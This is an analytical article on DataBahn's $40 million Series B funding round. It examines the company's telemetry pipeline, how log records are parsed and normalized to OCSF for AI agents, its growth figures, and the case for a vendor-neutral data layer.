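# DataBahn's $40 million funding round and the bet on a data layer for AI agents

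## The company, the funding round and the basic terms

DataBahn is a software company in the Dallas area. Its product collects the records that a large organization's computers produce, cleans them, removes some and sends the rest to the systems that need them. On 30 July 2026 the company announced a $40 million Series B, the second of the lettered rounds in which a young company sells shares to venture investors. Insight Partners, a New York software investor with more than $90 billion under management, led the round. Earlier backers Forgepoint Capital, GTM Capital and S3 Ventures invested again, and DataBahn has now raised $59 million in total. The company plans to spend the new money on research and product development, and on offering mid-sized companies a product built for very large ones (DataBahn, 2026).

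DataBahn is betting that every large business will need a separate layer of software to select, prepare and govern the data its AI agents use. It calls this layer an "agentic data control plane", borrowing the networking term for the part of a network that sets the routes rather than carrying the traffic. The Next Web's *The unsexy layer AI agents actually need*, a news report on the round, described the field as crowded and said DataBahn still has to prove that the category is real. Few people would dispute that AI agents need good data, but it is much less clear whether a company that already owns several systems for storing and routing data should buy a separate product to supply it.

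### Logs, and why they became expensive

Telemetry means the records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity. When an employee mistypes a password, the login server writes a log, a line recording the time, the account and the failed attempt. Logs are the form of telemetry that matters most here. Telemetry also includes metrics, which are measurements taken at intervals, such as how full a disk is, and traces, which follow a single request through the programs that handle it.

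Security teams want these records in one place, which a SIEM (security information and event management) system provides. It collects logs, lets analysts search them and raises alerts, for example when one account fails to log in fifty times in a minute and then succeeds. In its guidance for buyers, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, notes that a SIEM saves investigators from having to log in to each machine and gather its logs by hand.

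The problem is price, because many vendors charge for a SIEM by the volume of data that goes into it. Petri's *CISA Releases Strategic Guidance to Strengthen SIEM and SOAR Deployment*, an article on the same guidance, passed on the warning that these charges add up quickly in large organizations. The security team has little control over the volume, since each new laptop, office and cloud service adds log lines whether or not anyone is attacking the company.

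Companies also send their SIEMs a lot of data that has little to do with catching intruders. In an interview for TFiR's *How DataBahn’s $17M Series A is Solving the Enterprise “Hairy Ball of Data Engineering”*, DataBahn's co-founder and president, Nithya Nareshkumar, said the SIEM became a catch-all store, filled largely to satisfy compliance requirements, and that only 20 to 30% of telemetry typically bears on security. If a company sends 1,000 gigabytes a day to its SIEM and a quarter of it is relevant, the company pays the SIEM's price on 750 gigabytes a day that its analysts have no use for. DataBahn sells a remedy for this problem and the interview cites no measurement, so I would not rely on the exact percentage. But the Australian guidance supports the general complaint, cautioning that an organization collecting logs mainly for compliance may find a SIEM neither the most suitable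 nor the most cost-effective tool.

One response is a telemetry pipeline, which is software that sits between the systems that produce telemetry and those that use it, and parses, filters, enriches and routes the records. It could drop a printer's hourly message that it is still connected, pass a failed login to the SIEM, and send a record of an ordinary website visit to a data lake. A data lake is cheap bulk storage that holds records in open file formats until someone needs to search them. It suits records that an auditor may ask for once in three years. DataBahn originally offered to put a telemetry pipeline in front of the SIEM and let customers keep the remaining records in a data lake of their choice.

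None of this involved AI agents using the data. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as searches and databases. If an engineer asks why the payroll system is slow, the agent might search the logs, read the results, look up which programs changed that morning, and search again before answering.

Every record an AI agent reads costs money, because language models are billed by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. At four characters to the token, a log line of 200 characters comes to 50 tokens, and a million such lines to 50 million. A company that gives its agents raw logs therefore has another bill that rises with volume. SiliconANGLE's *DataBahn raises $40M as AI agents queue up for enterprise telemetry* (2026) pointed out that this comes on top of storage and the fees cloud providers charge for moving data. DataBahn is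 offering companies facing this bill an extended version of the product it built for the older problem of log volume.

### From security logs to a "control plane"

Nanda Santhana, a co-founder and the chief executive, was a founding member of Vaau, a security company that Sun Microsystems bought in 2008, and stayed on through Oracle's purchase of Sun. Santhana then joined the founding team of Securonix, which detects threats by analyzing large volumes of data, and spent almost 12 years there. Nareshkumar, the other founder, worked at JPMorgan for 13 years, finishing as an executive director in wealth management, and later became a managing director at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles trades for the US securities industry. Blocks and Files' *Databahn thinks your SIEM data is mostly wasted* describes both careers and dates the company's founding to July 2023.

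Other outlets give a later date. BigDATAwire's *With $17M in Funding, DataBahn Pushes AI Agents to Reinvent the Enterprise* (2025) gives July 2024, and SiliconANGLE also gives 2024. The earlier year seems more likely, because in June 2025, only eleven months after July 2024, the company described results for large customers achieved "in under two years". Sources also differ on the company's location. Dallas Innovates' *Plano’s DataBahn Raises $40M Series B Led by Insight Partners* places it in Plano, just north of Dallas, but another version of the same article and the company itself give Dallas.

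DataBahn's first outside money was seed funding, which lets a start-up build its product, from GTM Capital. Subtracting the later rounds from the published totals leaves about $2 million for the seed round, which Nareshkumar told TFiR in 2025 had come "in November", presumably November 2024. Forgepoint Capital, a venture firm that specializes in security, then led a $17 million Series A, with S3 Ventures and GTM Capital taking part. DataBahn announced the Series A on 26 June 2025, but the first closing took place on 25 April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the company's law firm. DataBahn announced its Series B fifteen months after that closing.

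During those months the company changed how it described itself more than what it did. In the Series A announcement, DataBahn (2025) described its product as a "security-native data pipeline platform" that was expanding from security into application and infrastructure monitoring. By the Series B it was saying that enterprises "no longer need another data pipeline". On 4 August 2026, five days after the round, DataBahn (2026) launched a product called Federated Search and Orchestration at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Federated search runs one query across several data stores without first copying the data to one place. The company had already advertised federated search capabilities in the Series A announcement.

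The customers DataBahn names give a fair picture of where its business stands. In 2025 it named CSL Behring, a maker of biological medicines, whose senior director of cybersecurity and threat intelligence praised the product for turning data from a cost into an asset. The 2026 announcement quotes two more customers. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canadians' pension money, had needed custom engineering for each new source of logs and could not easily tell whether critical systems were sending logs. Its security architecture lead credits DataBahn with a repeatable way to add sources and a quick way to find the gaps. These are useful functions of a telemetry pipeline, but they don't involve AI agents. Of the three customers, only MVB Bank of West Virginia mentions agents. Its chief information security officer called the product "key in supporting our fleet of AI agents".

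DataBahn also says its users include unnamed Fortune 100 companies in healthcare, finance, manufacturing and transportation. Even Max Wolff, the managing director who spoke for Insight Partners, said that enterprise leaders see DataBahn as foundational to their future *security* architecture. The public evidence of demand is therefore much stronger for the pipeline than for the layer the company is now raising money to build.

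### What the growth figures can support

The company published four figures with the round: revenue growth of more than 400% in a year, net revenue retention of 180%, no customer churn, and a 97% win rate in proofs of concept. These are impressive, but they overlap, which makes some of them less informative than they look.

Growth of 400% means that revenue rose fivefold, because the increase is added to the original amount. Net revenue retention compares what a fixed group of customers pays now with what it paid a year earlier, counting upgrades, reductions and departures. At 180%, a group that paid $1 million a year ago pays $1.8 million today. Churn is the loss of customers. A proof of concept is a trial in which a prospective buyer runs the software, usually on its own data, before deciding whether to buy it.

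Together, the first two figures imply that most of this year's revenue comes from customers who signed within the year. If last year's revenue is 1, this year's is 5, and last year's customers supply 1.8 of that. New customers must supply the other 3.2, or 64%. Growth was "more than" 400%, so their share could be higher. At 500% growth, it would be 70%.

This calculation assumes that both figures cover the same twelve months, use the same measure of revenue, and include every customer. The announcement does not confirm any of these assumptions, and the second makes a real difference. Companies often calculate retention from the yearly rate that customers are paying on a given date, but growth from the revenue booked over a whole year. Suppose DataBahn did this, and that it began the earlier year with no customers, signed them at an even pace during that year, and then saw their payments climb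 steadily to 1.8 times the starting rate over the next. The earlier year would include only half a year's revenue from the average customer, which would inflate the growth figure. Even in this case, which is deliberately unfavorable to the 64% estimate, customers who had joined within the year would account for 44% of revenue.

This matters for the claim of zero churn, because very few customers may have had the chance to leave. DataBahn's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, offers a contract for a fixed term and a committed volume of data, with access ending if the customer does not renew. A dissatisfied customer on these terms has little reason to leave early and would normally count as churn only at the renewal date. If DataBahn's contracts run for a year or more, hardly any of the customers signed in the past year have reached that date. The older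 customers may have renewed once or twice on one-year contracts, or not at all on three-year ones. Before they expanded, revenue from them was only a fifth of DataBahn's total today.

The retention figure is stronger evidence, because a customer who buys more has usually found some use for the product. But the marketplace listing sets the price by the gigabyte of data ingested, the same kind of pricing that made SIEMs expensive, so a customer's payments can rise simply because its machines produce more logs. One large customer can also raise the average for a small group. If ten customers each paid $100,000 last year, and nine still pay that while the tenth now pays $900,000, the total is $1.8 million and net revenue retention is 180%, even though nine of the ten have not expanded at all.

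Assuming ordinary rounding, a 97% win rate implies at least 29 trials, 28 of them won. If each win was a sale to a different customer, DataBahn has signed at least 28 customers, more than it has otherwise disclosed. The rate itself is harder to interpret, because DataBahn sells mainly through partners, such as resellers, who may bring in buyers already inclined to purchase, and because a company that is selective about which trials it starts will win most of them. The figure also excludes prospects who chose a rival or kept their existing tools before any trial began.

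The announcement does not include a revenue total, and Dallas Innovates noted that the company had not disclosed specific revenue or customer numbers. Without a total, fivefold growth could mean a rise from $1 million to $5 million or from $10 million to $50 million.

DataBahn did not publish a valuation with the round, and none appears in the press reports. The valuation can't be worked out from the $40 million alone, which would buy a fifth of a company worth $200 million or a tenth of one worth $400 million. In Axios' *Data startup DataBahn raises $17M Series A* (2025), Nareshkumar named Cribl as DataBahn's biggest competitor. Investors had valued Cribl at $3.5 billion in August 2024.

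## How DataBahn turns raw logs into data an agent can use

DataBahn's product has four main parts. Smart Edge collects records, Highway processes them and sends them on, Cruz is an AI assistant that builds and repairs the pipeline, and Reef stores information from the records about a company's machines and users. *DataBahn*, a brief by the analyst firm Intellyx, treats Smart Edge and Highway as the core of the platform and the other two as AI tools on top of it. To see what each part does, we can follow one record from the server that writes it to the agent that reads it.

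### Collecting and parsing one logon

Suppose somebody logs on to a payroll server over the network at 2:13 one morning. Windows records every successful logon as event 4624. According to Microsoft's reference page, *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, Windows writes this event on the computer being accessed. The payroll server therefore holds the record, which includes a field for the visitor's address. The record below is invented and shortened, but it uses Windows' own field names.

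```
ILLUSTRATION: the record before processing

EventID             4624
EventRecordID       884120
TimeCreated         2026-09-14T02:13:07.482Z
Computer            PAY-SRV-07.example.com
SubjectUserName     -
SubjectDomainName   -
TargetUserName      mlopez
TargetDomainName    EXAMPLE
LogonType           3
WorkstationName     -
IpAddress           198.51.100.23
IpPort              51544
KeyLength           0
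Message             An account was successfully logged on.
                    (several paragraphs explaining the fields)
```

DataBahn collects raw logs through a component called Smart Edge. *The Rise of Security Data Pipeline Platforms as a Control Plane*, a November 2025 market report by Taylor and Aghaizu, gives the fullest outside account of how DataBahn's parts work. It draws on product briefings, a questionnaire and interviews with customers. According to the report, Smart Edge can run as a small program on the server itself or collect logs remotely. Running on the server lowers the risk of losing records, while remote collection spares a company from installing and updating software on thousands of machines. For cloud services, Smart Edge asks the provider for new records on a schedule or receives them as the provider sends them.

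The record then passes to Highway, which parses it by splitting it into separate named values. This Windows record needs little parsing because its values already have names. OpenSSH, the usual program for logging on to Linux servers, would report a similar event in a sentence: `Accepted password for mlopez from 198.51.100.23 port 51544 ssh2`. A parser has to know where in that sentence to find the account, the address and the port. DataBahn advertises ready-made connections for more than 600 sources, so that customers don't have to write a parser for each one.

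The customer can choose where this processing happens. DataBahn separates the console, where staff set the rules, from the engine that applies them. A customer can run the engine in its own data center or cloud account while DataBahn hosts the console, so the payroll record doesn't have to pass through DataBahn's systems on its way to storage.

### Rewriting the record in a common schema

Windows stores the visitor's address under `IpAddress`, OpenSSH puts it after the word "from", and other products use other names. Normalization rewrites every record in one set of fields, so anyone searching for an address doesn't have to know how each product records it.

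The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is one such set. Splunk, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, IBM and other companies presented it at Black Hat in 2022, and anyone can use it. It defines standard objects, such as a user, a device or a network endpoint, and standard types of event that refer to those objects. Query, which sells federated search, argues in a walk-through of the standard that this nesting is an advantage over older flat formats, in which an analyst can lose track of the many fields that might hold an address.

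After normalization, the removal of unneeded fields and the addition of some context, the logon might look like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION: the same record after processing

{
  "class_uid": 3002,
  "category_uid": 3,
  "activity_id": 1,
  "type_uid": 300201,
  "time": 1789351987482,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "logon_type_id": 3,
  "user": { "name": "mlopez", "domain": "EXAMPLE" },
  "src_endpoint": { "ip": "198.51.100.23", "port": 51544 },
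  "dst_endpoint": { "hostname": "PAY-SRV-07.example.com" },
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.3.0",
    "uid": "884120",
    "product": { "vendor_name": "Microsoft", "name": "Windows" }
  },
  "enrichments": [
    { "name": "dst_endpoint.hostname",
      "value": "PAY-SRV-07.example.com",
      "data": { "owner": "Payroll", "personal_data": true } }
  ]
}
```

Bindplane's *OCSF Standardization*, the manual page of another pipeline product, explains the simple rules behind the numbers at the top. Class 3002 is Authentication. Dividing the class by 1,000 and dropping the remainder gives the category, 3. Activity 1 is a logon, and multiplying the class by 100 and adding the activity gives the type, 300201. To find every logon in the company, an agent can search for that one number, whichever product wrote the original record. The time is now in milliseconds since the start of 1970, which software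 can sort easily, though it is hard for a person to read.

A record can follow all these rules and still be wrong. In Query's walk-through, the raw Windows event gives a process number as `0x253`, which is base 16 for 595, but the OCSF version gives it as 253. A program checking the record against the schema would accept 253 because it is a whole number, but an analyst looking for process 595 would not find it.

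Accounts can cause a more serious error of the same kind. Event 4624 has fields for two accounts: the "subject", which requested the logon, and the account that logged on. In Query's example, the subject is the computer's own account and the account that logged on is the built-in SYSTEM account. A mapping that swapped them would produce a valid record that listed the wrong account as the one that logged on. There is also no official set of correct mappings to check against. The OCSF project publishes example mappings, but warns that they are not a "gold standard".

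### Removing, adding and routing

Several fields in the original record hold only a dash or a zero, and Windows adds the same paragraphs of explanation to every event of this type. Highway can drop both, and DataBahn says its platform cuts telemetry volume by 40 to 70% overall. A pipeline can also remove duplicates, which can occur when the network fails before the server gets confirmation that a record has arrived, and the server sends it again. An account can log on twice within a second, so two nearly identical records are not always duplicates. It is safer to check the record number, 884120 here, as long as the pipeline compares it only with numbers from the same log on the same machine.

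Removing a field can also disable an alert. Suppose a SIEM rule looks for network logons to payroll servers at night. Windows records network logons as logon type 3, so the rule would stop working if somebody removed the `LogonType` field to save space. JamesAde (2026) writes in *Microsoft partners with DataBahn to accelerate enterprise deployments for Microsoft Sentinel*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that the integration with Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, checks for conflicts between the pipeline's filters and the detection rules that depend on the data. Microsoft sells DataBahn through its marketplace and so has an interest in the partnership, but it is also well placed to know what the integration does.

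Enrichment adds facts that the original record did not contain. In the illustration, the pipeline has looked up the server and added that it belongs to the payroll department and holds personal data. An agent reading the record can see why the logon matters without a second search. Adding some facts immediately can also prevent errors, because those facts change. An office network may assign the same address to a finance laptop on Monday and a visitor's phone on Friday. Looking up the address on Friday would then give the wrong device for Monday's record.

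Highway then routes the result. A night-time logon to a payroll server from an unfamiliar address should go to the SIEM, perhaps with a copy to the data lake. Windows also writes event 4624 whenever a background service starts under one of the computer's own accounts, and most of those records can go straight to the lake. A company with two SIEMs may need the same logon in two schemas. Taylor and Aghaizu report that Cruz can convert records to OCSF and to several product-specific formats, including Splunk's and Microsoft's, which makes it easier to feed both systems or switch from one to the other.

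Outside accounts give reasonable evidence that this part of the product works. A senior cybersecurity director at BD, a medical technology company, told Taylor and Aghaizu that DataBahn had helped combine twelve Sentinel installations, left over from years of acquisitions, into one architecture in less than six weeks. On AWS Marketplace, an anonymous reviewer who puts DataBahn in front of Sentinel reported getting clean and consistent data from the start, but complained that dropped logs and parsing failures can be hard to trace. Four reviews are too few to show how common this problem is, but it matters because DataBahn sits between a company and its security records.

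### When a source changes its format

These steps rely on each source keeping the same format, but software suppliers change their formats fairly often. *When Your Parser Breaks*, a post by DataBahn competitor Axoflow, gives an example of this schema drift. Version 11.1 of PAN-OS, the software on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, added seven fields to the traffic log and replaced two others. According to Axoflow, a parser written for version 10 would keep running without an error while reading the wrong columns and passing bad data to the detection rules.

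The Windows record would fail differently because its values have names. If an update renamed `IpAddress` to `SourceIp`, the mapping would look for `IpAddress` and find nothing. According to Bindplane's manual, its own product leaves a missing field out of the OCSF record. If the schema requires that field, the product by default drops the entire record and logs an error. But a source address is optional for a logon, since some people log on at the keyboard. The record would therefore pass the check without its address, and a later search for 198.51.100.23 would miss it.

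DataBahn addresses this problem with Cruz, which Taylor and Aghaizu describe as monitoring data flow, schema quality and the health of each source. In this example, an obvious sign would be that almost every network logon had an address yesterday and none has one today.

Cruz then has to write a parser for the new format. DataBahn's announcements do not explain how, but Bindplane's manual describes a comparable feature. A language model reads a sample record, chooses the OCSF class, and drafts a filter and a list of field mappings. Software checks the draft against the schema. If required fields are missing, it returns the errors to the model for another attempt. A person reviews the mappings before using them, and Bindplane tells customers to always compare them with their actual data.

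It is less clear how often a person approves Cruz's changes. Taylor and Aghaizu write that Cruz works "under human approval and review" and records each change. When DataBahn launched Cruz in January 2025, it called the product an autopilot that handles schema drift automatically, but also promised "human oversight" (DataBahn, 2025). A few months later, Nareshkumar told TFiR that in many cases Cruz takes corrective action without manual intervention.

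A later announcement suggests that these are different ways of running the product. Help Net Security's *DataBahn brings AI-driven intelligence into the security pipeline* describes tiers that the company introduced soon after its Microsoft partnership in March 2026. In the AI Assist tier, AI agents point out problems but do not act on them, while in AI Autonomy they create connectors and repair pipelines themselves. A customer who wants a person to approve every new parser should therefore make sure the product is set up that way.

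The same announcement introduced the Agent Farm, a group of six agents that take on much of the work DataBahn had previously credited to Cruz. Pulse watches for schema drift, and Forge builds and maintains connectors. Signal checks that records reach their destinations, Atlas keeps an inventory of machines and users, Compass looks for types of attack that the company cannot currently detect, and Sentry protects sensitive data. The faster onboarding DataBahn cited came from "early design partners", customers who try a product while the supplier is still developing it, so their results may not be typical.

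A human reviewer who only checks that a new parser's output fits the schema would approve the wrong process number and the swapped accounts. A better check is to run the parser on records whose correct contents are known, including some rare ones, and compare the results field by field.

### What research on log parsing adds

Academic research gives some idea of where language models go wrong with logs, although researchers use "log parsing" more narrowly than DataBahn does, to mean separating the fixed words of a message from the values that change. For the OpenSSH message above, the correct result is the template `Accepted password for <*> from <*> port <*> ssh2`, with an account, an address and a port as the three values.

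Older parsers such as Drain find templates from the form of the messages, without using what the words mean. Newer ones use a language model. *SCOPE* (2026) proposes a parser that combines the two approaches and compares it with several of each. Among the model-based parsers it compares, LILAC gives the model worked examples with each request, while LogBatcher and LUNAR give it groups of messages together, without examples.

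Sending every message to a language model would be slow and expensive, so researchers try to use the model less. *MicLog* (2026) notes that LILAC stores the templates it has worked out and can reuse them for messages it recognizes. *DeepParse* (2026) has the model write regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, and combines them with a conventional parser. That approach is probably the closest to what DataBahn describes. If Cruz writes a parser once and Highway applies it to millions of records, the company pays for the model's work mainly when a format is new or has changed.

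*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, describes measures that distinguish the main types of parsing error. A parser can merge messages that should be separate. Because "Accepted password" and "Failed password" differ in only one word, it might treat that word as a variable and put successful and failed logons under one template. A parser can also split one type of message into many, for example by treating each account name as fixed text and creating a new template for every user. Or it can misplace the boundary of a value. If it stores `198.51.100.23 port 51544` as a single value, a search for exactly `198.51.100.23` will find nothing.

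The papers measure accuracy in several ways, and the choice of measure greatly affects the score. *MicLog* defines parsing accuracy as the share of all messages that the parser handles correctly. Template accuracy is the share of templates it gets right, so a rare type of message counts as much as a common one. Suppose a log has a million messages and 50 templates, and the five most common templates cover 990,000 of the messages. A parser that gets only those five right, and produces 45 wrong templates for the rest, has a parsing accuracy of 99% and a template accuracy of 10%.

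The template figure is usually more important for security work, because signs of an attack are often rare. *LLM4Log* warns that, for logs in general, frequent templates can dominate an average and hide failures on rare events that matter for diagnosis. Neither the launch announcement for Cruz nor the coverage of the Agent Farm gives either figure. A buyer who gets one from DataBahn should ask which measure it is and which logs it covers.

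Even a strong published score would be hard to apply to DataBahn. Most of the recent papers use Loghub-2.0, a collection of 14 sets of logs with more than 50 million messages and 3,488 templates. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (2025) lists the sources of these logs, which include Hadoop, Linux, Apache and several supercomputers, but no firewall and no version of Windows. It also compares five versions of the collection's answer key, because research groups have corrected the templates differently. *LLM4Log* notes that differences in datasets, settings and reported measures also limit direct comparison between papers.

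The research also leaves out much of what makes the Windows record difficult. A parser can identify `mlopez` as a variable without determining whether it names the account that logged on or the account that requested the logon, and normalization depends on that distinction. I think the research is a good guide to the errors to test for, but not an estimate of how often Cruz makes them.

### What DataBahn added in August 2026

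The steps so far happen before or while a record is stored. The products DataBahn launched on 4 August 2026 are mainly for people and agents who query the records later. In the announcement, DataBahn (2026) explained that companies trying to control SIEM costs had spread records across data lakes, cloud storage and archives, each with its own query language and access rules. This saved money but made investigations harder. DataBahn's own pipeline helps companies spread records this way, so the company is partly selling a solution to a problem that its earlier product makes worse.

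The launch had four main parts. The first is federated search, which takes questions in ordinary language. DataBahn says it can also search raw files that nobody has yet connected to the pipeline.

Reef is now a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. It might record that an address belongs to a server, that the payroll department owns the server, and that the server can connect to two databases. A search for the address can then return the device, its owner and its "blast radius", the other systems that an attacker in control of the device could affect.

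Lumen is an AI agent for investigating threats. An analyst describes what to look for, and Lumen runs the searches, connects the results and returns a timeline with citations to the evidence. MCP Hub is a gateway for a customer's other AI agents. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, so a company does not need to build a separate connection between every agent and every system. The gateway also applies permissions and keeps an audit trail.

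Some of these features predate the launch. DataBahn (2025) introduced Reef in April 2025 as a searchable layer of information about a company's data, along with an MCP server that linked it to Cruz. Three months later, Intellyx described Reef as a chatbot. In November 2025, Taylor and Aghaizu credited it with federated search and finding gaps and overlaps in a company's data. Lumen appears to be the clearest addition, while the other parts extend or repackage features DataBahn had already advertised.

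DataBahn describes the August release as generally available, so customers should be able to buy it now. But the announcement does not name a customer using the new features or give figures on how often Lumen's conclusions are correct or how often Reef links an address to the wrong device.

### One question across three stores

Suppose the company learns in late November, ten weeks after the logon, that an attacker has been using the address 198.51.100.23. An engineer asks an AI agent which company machines that address has contacted. The example is invented, but the steps follow DataBahn's description of its products.

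The agent sends the question through MCP Hub, and federated search turns it into a separate query for each store. The SIEM keeps records for only 30 days, so the September logon is no longer there, but a copy is in the data lake. The company also has an archive of raw firewall logs that nobody has normalized. The searches find six records:

| Where the search looked | What it found | How the records identify the machines |
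|---|---|---|
| SIEM, past 30 days | 1 successful logon | PAY-SRV-07 |
| Data lake, in OCSF | 2 successful logons | PAY-SRV-07, FILE-SRV-02 |
| Archive of raw firewall logs | 3 connections | 10.20.0.7, 10.20.0.15, 10.20.0.31 |

The data lake is easy to search because the pipeline has already put the visitor's address in `src_endpoint.ip` and the machine's name in `dst_endpoint.hostname`. The firewall archive is harder because each line contains two addresses, and a simple text search would return connections in both directions, including those that the company's machines made to the attacker. The software therefore still has to parse these logs, only later, to work out which address started each connection. Taylor and Aghaizu report that DataBahn builds small indexes of new log sources and infers their format, which would help, but a mistake at this stage could reverse the meaning of the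 answer.

Reef then matches the names with the addresses. It identifies 10.20.0.7 as PAY-SRV-07, 10.20.0.15 as FILE-SRV-02, and 10.20.0.31 as a test server with no recorded owner, so the six records concern three machines. Dates matter here as much as they do in enrichment. DataBahn calls Reef a "live" graph, which is useful for finding out who owns a server today, but the engineer investigating needs to know which machine had the address in September. If Reef keeps only the current state, it could send the engineer to the wrong machine.

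Lumen could then check what `mlopez` did after logging on and arrange the events in a timeline. The timeline might cite Windows record 884120 as evidence for the first logon. The engineer could then check the original record, if the company had kept a copy.

The test server shows how the pipeline can affect the answer. The firewall recorded a connection to it, but there is no record of a logon. The attacker may have failed to get in, or the server may have stopped sending its logs in August, in which case the missing record wouldn't tell us whether the attacker logged on. Highway and Cruz monitor for sources that stop sending logs, so DataBahn should be able to attach a warning to the answer. The August announcement does not list such a feature, but it would be a good reason to buy search and a pipeline from the same company.

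This link between collecting data and answering questions could make DataBahn's product more than a telemetry pipeline. A pipeline applies rules written before the question came up, and it does nothing more once the record arrives. An agent often needs records that did not seem important when they were collected, along with an explanation of what they refer to. Federated search alone would not set DataBahn apart, because Cribl, its largest competitor, already lets customers search data where it is stored. DataBahn's stronger claim is that it combines search with the pipeline, the graph and the gateway.

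The combination also changes DataBahn's market position. In November 2025, Taylor and Aghaizu saw it as a strength that DataBahn had deliberately stayed out of threat detection and the kinds of analysis that SIEMs perform. Nine months later the company launched an agent that hunts for threats, which brings it closer to competing with some of the security products it supplies with data.

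## The case for an independent data layer

Companies can often get a pipeline, a search tool and a gateway for their agents from suppliers they already pay. DataBahn's main argument for buying from an independent supplier instead is neutrality, meaning that the supplier has no stake in which store, security product or AI model the customer uses. In its funding announcement, DataBahn (2026) promised "any source, any destination, any model, no vendor lock-in". Lock-in is the cost and trouble of leaving a supplier, which can keep customers paying for a product they no longer like.

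### Who should decide where the data goes

The argument for an independent data layer starts with the number of systems a large company runs. Software Analyst Cyber Research (SACR), a firm that studies the security market, estimated in its *Market Guide 2025* that most organizations use more than 40 to 50 security tools, each with its own log format. Acquisitions add more systems, which is how BD ended up with twelve Sentinel installations. A company may also use one supplier's AI model to write code and another's to investigate alerts.

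Most of these suppliers earn more when they hold or process more of the customer's data. Splunk, the SIEM company that Cisco bought for $28 billion in 2024, built its business on charging by the gigabyte. According to SACR's *From Pipeline to Platform*, a Splunk license for 600 gigabytes a day can easily cost more than $1 million a year. If a filter removed half of that volume and a $1 million bill fell in proportion, the customer would save $500,000 a year and Splunk would lose the same amount. Splunk could still build a good filter, but it has much less reason than its customer to want one. Companies that sell language models by the token have a similar incentive, since they earn more when an agent reads a thousand raw log lines than when it reads a short summary.

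A supplier can also gain by making data hard to take out. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, compared its rivals' export options and described putting data in as "always frictionless" and getting it out as "licensed, delayed, or degraded". Elastic says CrowdStrike's customers need a paid add-on to export their raw telemetry, and that the add-on delivers files in batches rather than as a live stream. It also says CrowdStrike deletes the files after seven days if they are in storage CrowdStrike manages. Elastic competes with CrowdStrike and chose what to compare, but it links each claim to the other vendor's documentation, so buyers can check them.

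If suppliers profit from holding data, the company that decides which data moves should not profit from any of the possible destinations. DataBahn's chief executive, Nanda Santhana, described the task as "intelligently orchestrating the right data at the right time". Max Wolff of Insight Partners, which owns part of DataBahn, predicted that the next generation of enterprise infrastructure will be defined by how well it orchestrates data for AI rather than by where the data is stored. If he is right, data stores will become more or less interchangeable and the profit will go to whoever chooses among them, which is the role DataBahn hopes to fill.

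Cribl reached much the same position earlier. SACR describes Cribl's philosophy as keeping the data-processing engine separate from the security product, so that specialist companies can build on it. Realm Security, a smaller entrant founded in 2024 with a $15 million Series A, also sells a stand-alone pipeline.

DataBahn charges by the gigabyte ingested, so in principle it earns the same whether a record goes on to Splunk, Sentinel or cheap storage. That makes it neutral between destinations, but it still earns more when customers ingest more data. Other pricing models weaken this incentive. Taylor and Aghaizu report that Datadog prices its pipeline mainly by the computing power it uses, and that Abstract Security does not tie its license to volume when customers host the software themselves.

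Storage is a second complication. DataBahn offers an optional data lake but does not push customers toward it, while Cribl's lake is one of its main products. A supplier with its own lake has at least a small interest in where customers store their records, so neutrality is a matter of degree even before either company starts selling security tools.

### Replacing a SIEM without rebuilding every connection

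The most practical argument for an independent layer is that it makes the systems around it easier to replace. A company that had connected 200 sources directly to its SIEM would have to redo each connection to change SIEMs. If the sources sent their records to a pipeline instead, the company would only have to add one new destination and convert the records to the new SIEM's format. It could also feed both SIEMs for a few months and compare their results before switching off the old one.

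Reddit's engineers did something close to this, according to SACR. They used Cribl to send events to both Splunk and a new system built on Kafka and BigQuery, tools for moving and querying large amounts of data. Once they had validated the new system, they could turn Splunk off. The change required a new routing rule but no changes to the sources.

A large Canadian bank told SACR that moving from IBM's QRadar to Splunk Cloud took nine months with Cribl, compared with about a year for earlier migrations. This is one customer's comparison, and the earlier migrations may have been larger or harder. But a saving of about a quarter is plausible, because reconnecting the data sources is only part of the work.

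Much of the remaining lock-in is in the detection rules. A rule that looks for night-time logons to payroll servers uses the SIEM's query language and field names. Axoflow's *Breaking Free from Vendor Lock-in* points out that Splunk and Elastic each prefer their own schema, and recommends normalizing records to a shared one such as OCSF before they reach the SIEM. This would keep the field names stable after a switch, but someone would still have to rewrite the rules in the new query language and test that they catch the same attacks.

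The same reasoning applies to AI agents. DataBahn says its product "keeps working when a tool underneath it is swapped". If the company in the earlier example had replaced its SIEM in October, the engineer's agent could still have looked up 198.51.100.23 the same way in November, as long as somebody had connected the new SIEM to the search. An agent connected directly to the old SIEM would need a new connection.

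However, the customer also becomes dependent on DataBahn, and replacing many dependencies with one is worthwhile only if the customer can leave at a reasonable cost. A company that leaves has to rebuild its parsers, filters and routing rules, and if it bought the August products, it also has to replace the knowledge graph and the agents' permissions. Some pipeline companies have made leaving a little easier. Abstract Security lets customers export their pipelines as text files, and VirtualMetric runs pipelines written in Elastic's syntax. DataBahn customers can manage their pipelines as code, which gives them a copy of the rules, but a competitor's product may not be able to run it.

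### What practitioners told SACR

Taylor and Aghaizu's November 2025 report for SACR is the best outside evidence on whether customers care about an independent data layer. The practitioners they spoke to had usually bought a pipeline to cut the cost of logs and then found they valued the control it gave them. "We are deciding what matters and where it should live," one told them. Varun Singhal, who manages security operations at the solar company Sunrun, said DataBahn had let the team add sources it had been avoiding because of license limits or missing connectors.

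Any competent pipeline could provide those benefits, whoever owned it, but many of these organizations had chosen independent ones so that they could change destinations freely. As large security vendors bought pipeline companies, customers feared that the new owners would favor their own products and neglect connections to rival products. One practitioner expected to end up "back where we started, everything re-bundled under one large platform". Others feared that the pipelines would improve more slowly once their development had to fit a larger company's plans.

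These were mostly fears about the future. Many of the acquired companies told SACR that they planned to keep offering a stand-alone pipeline without requiring customers to use the parent's products. Taylor and Aghaizu left open whether the companies would do so.

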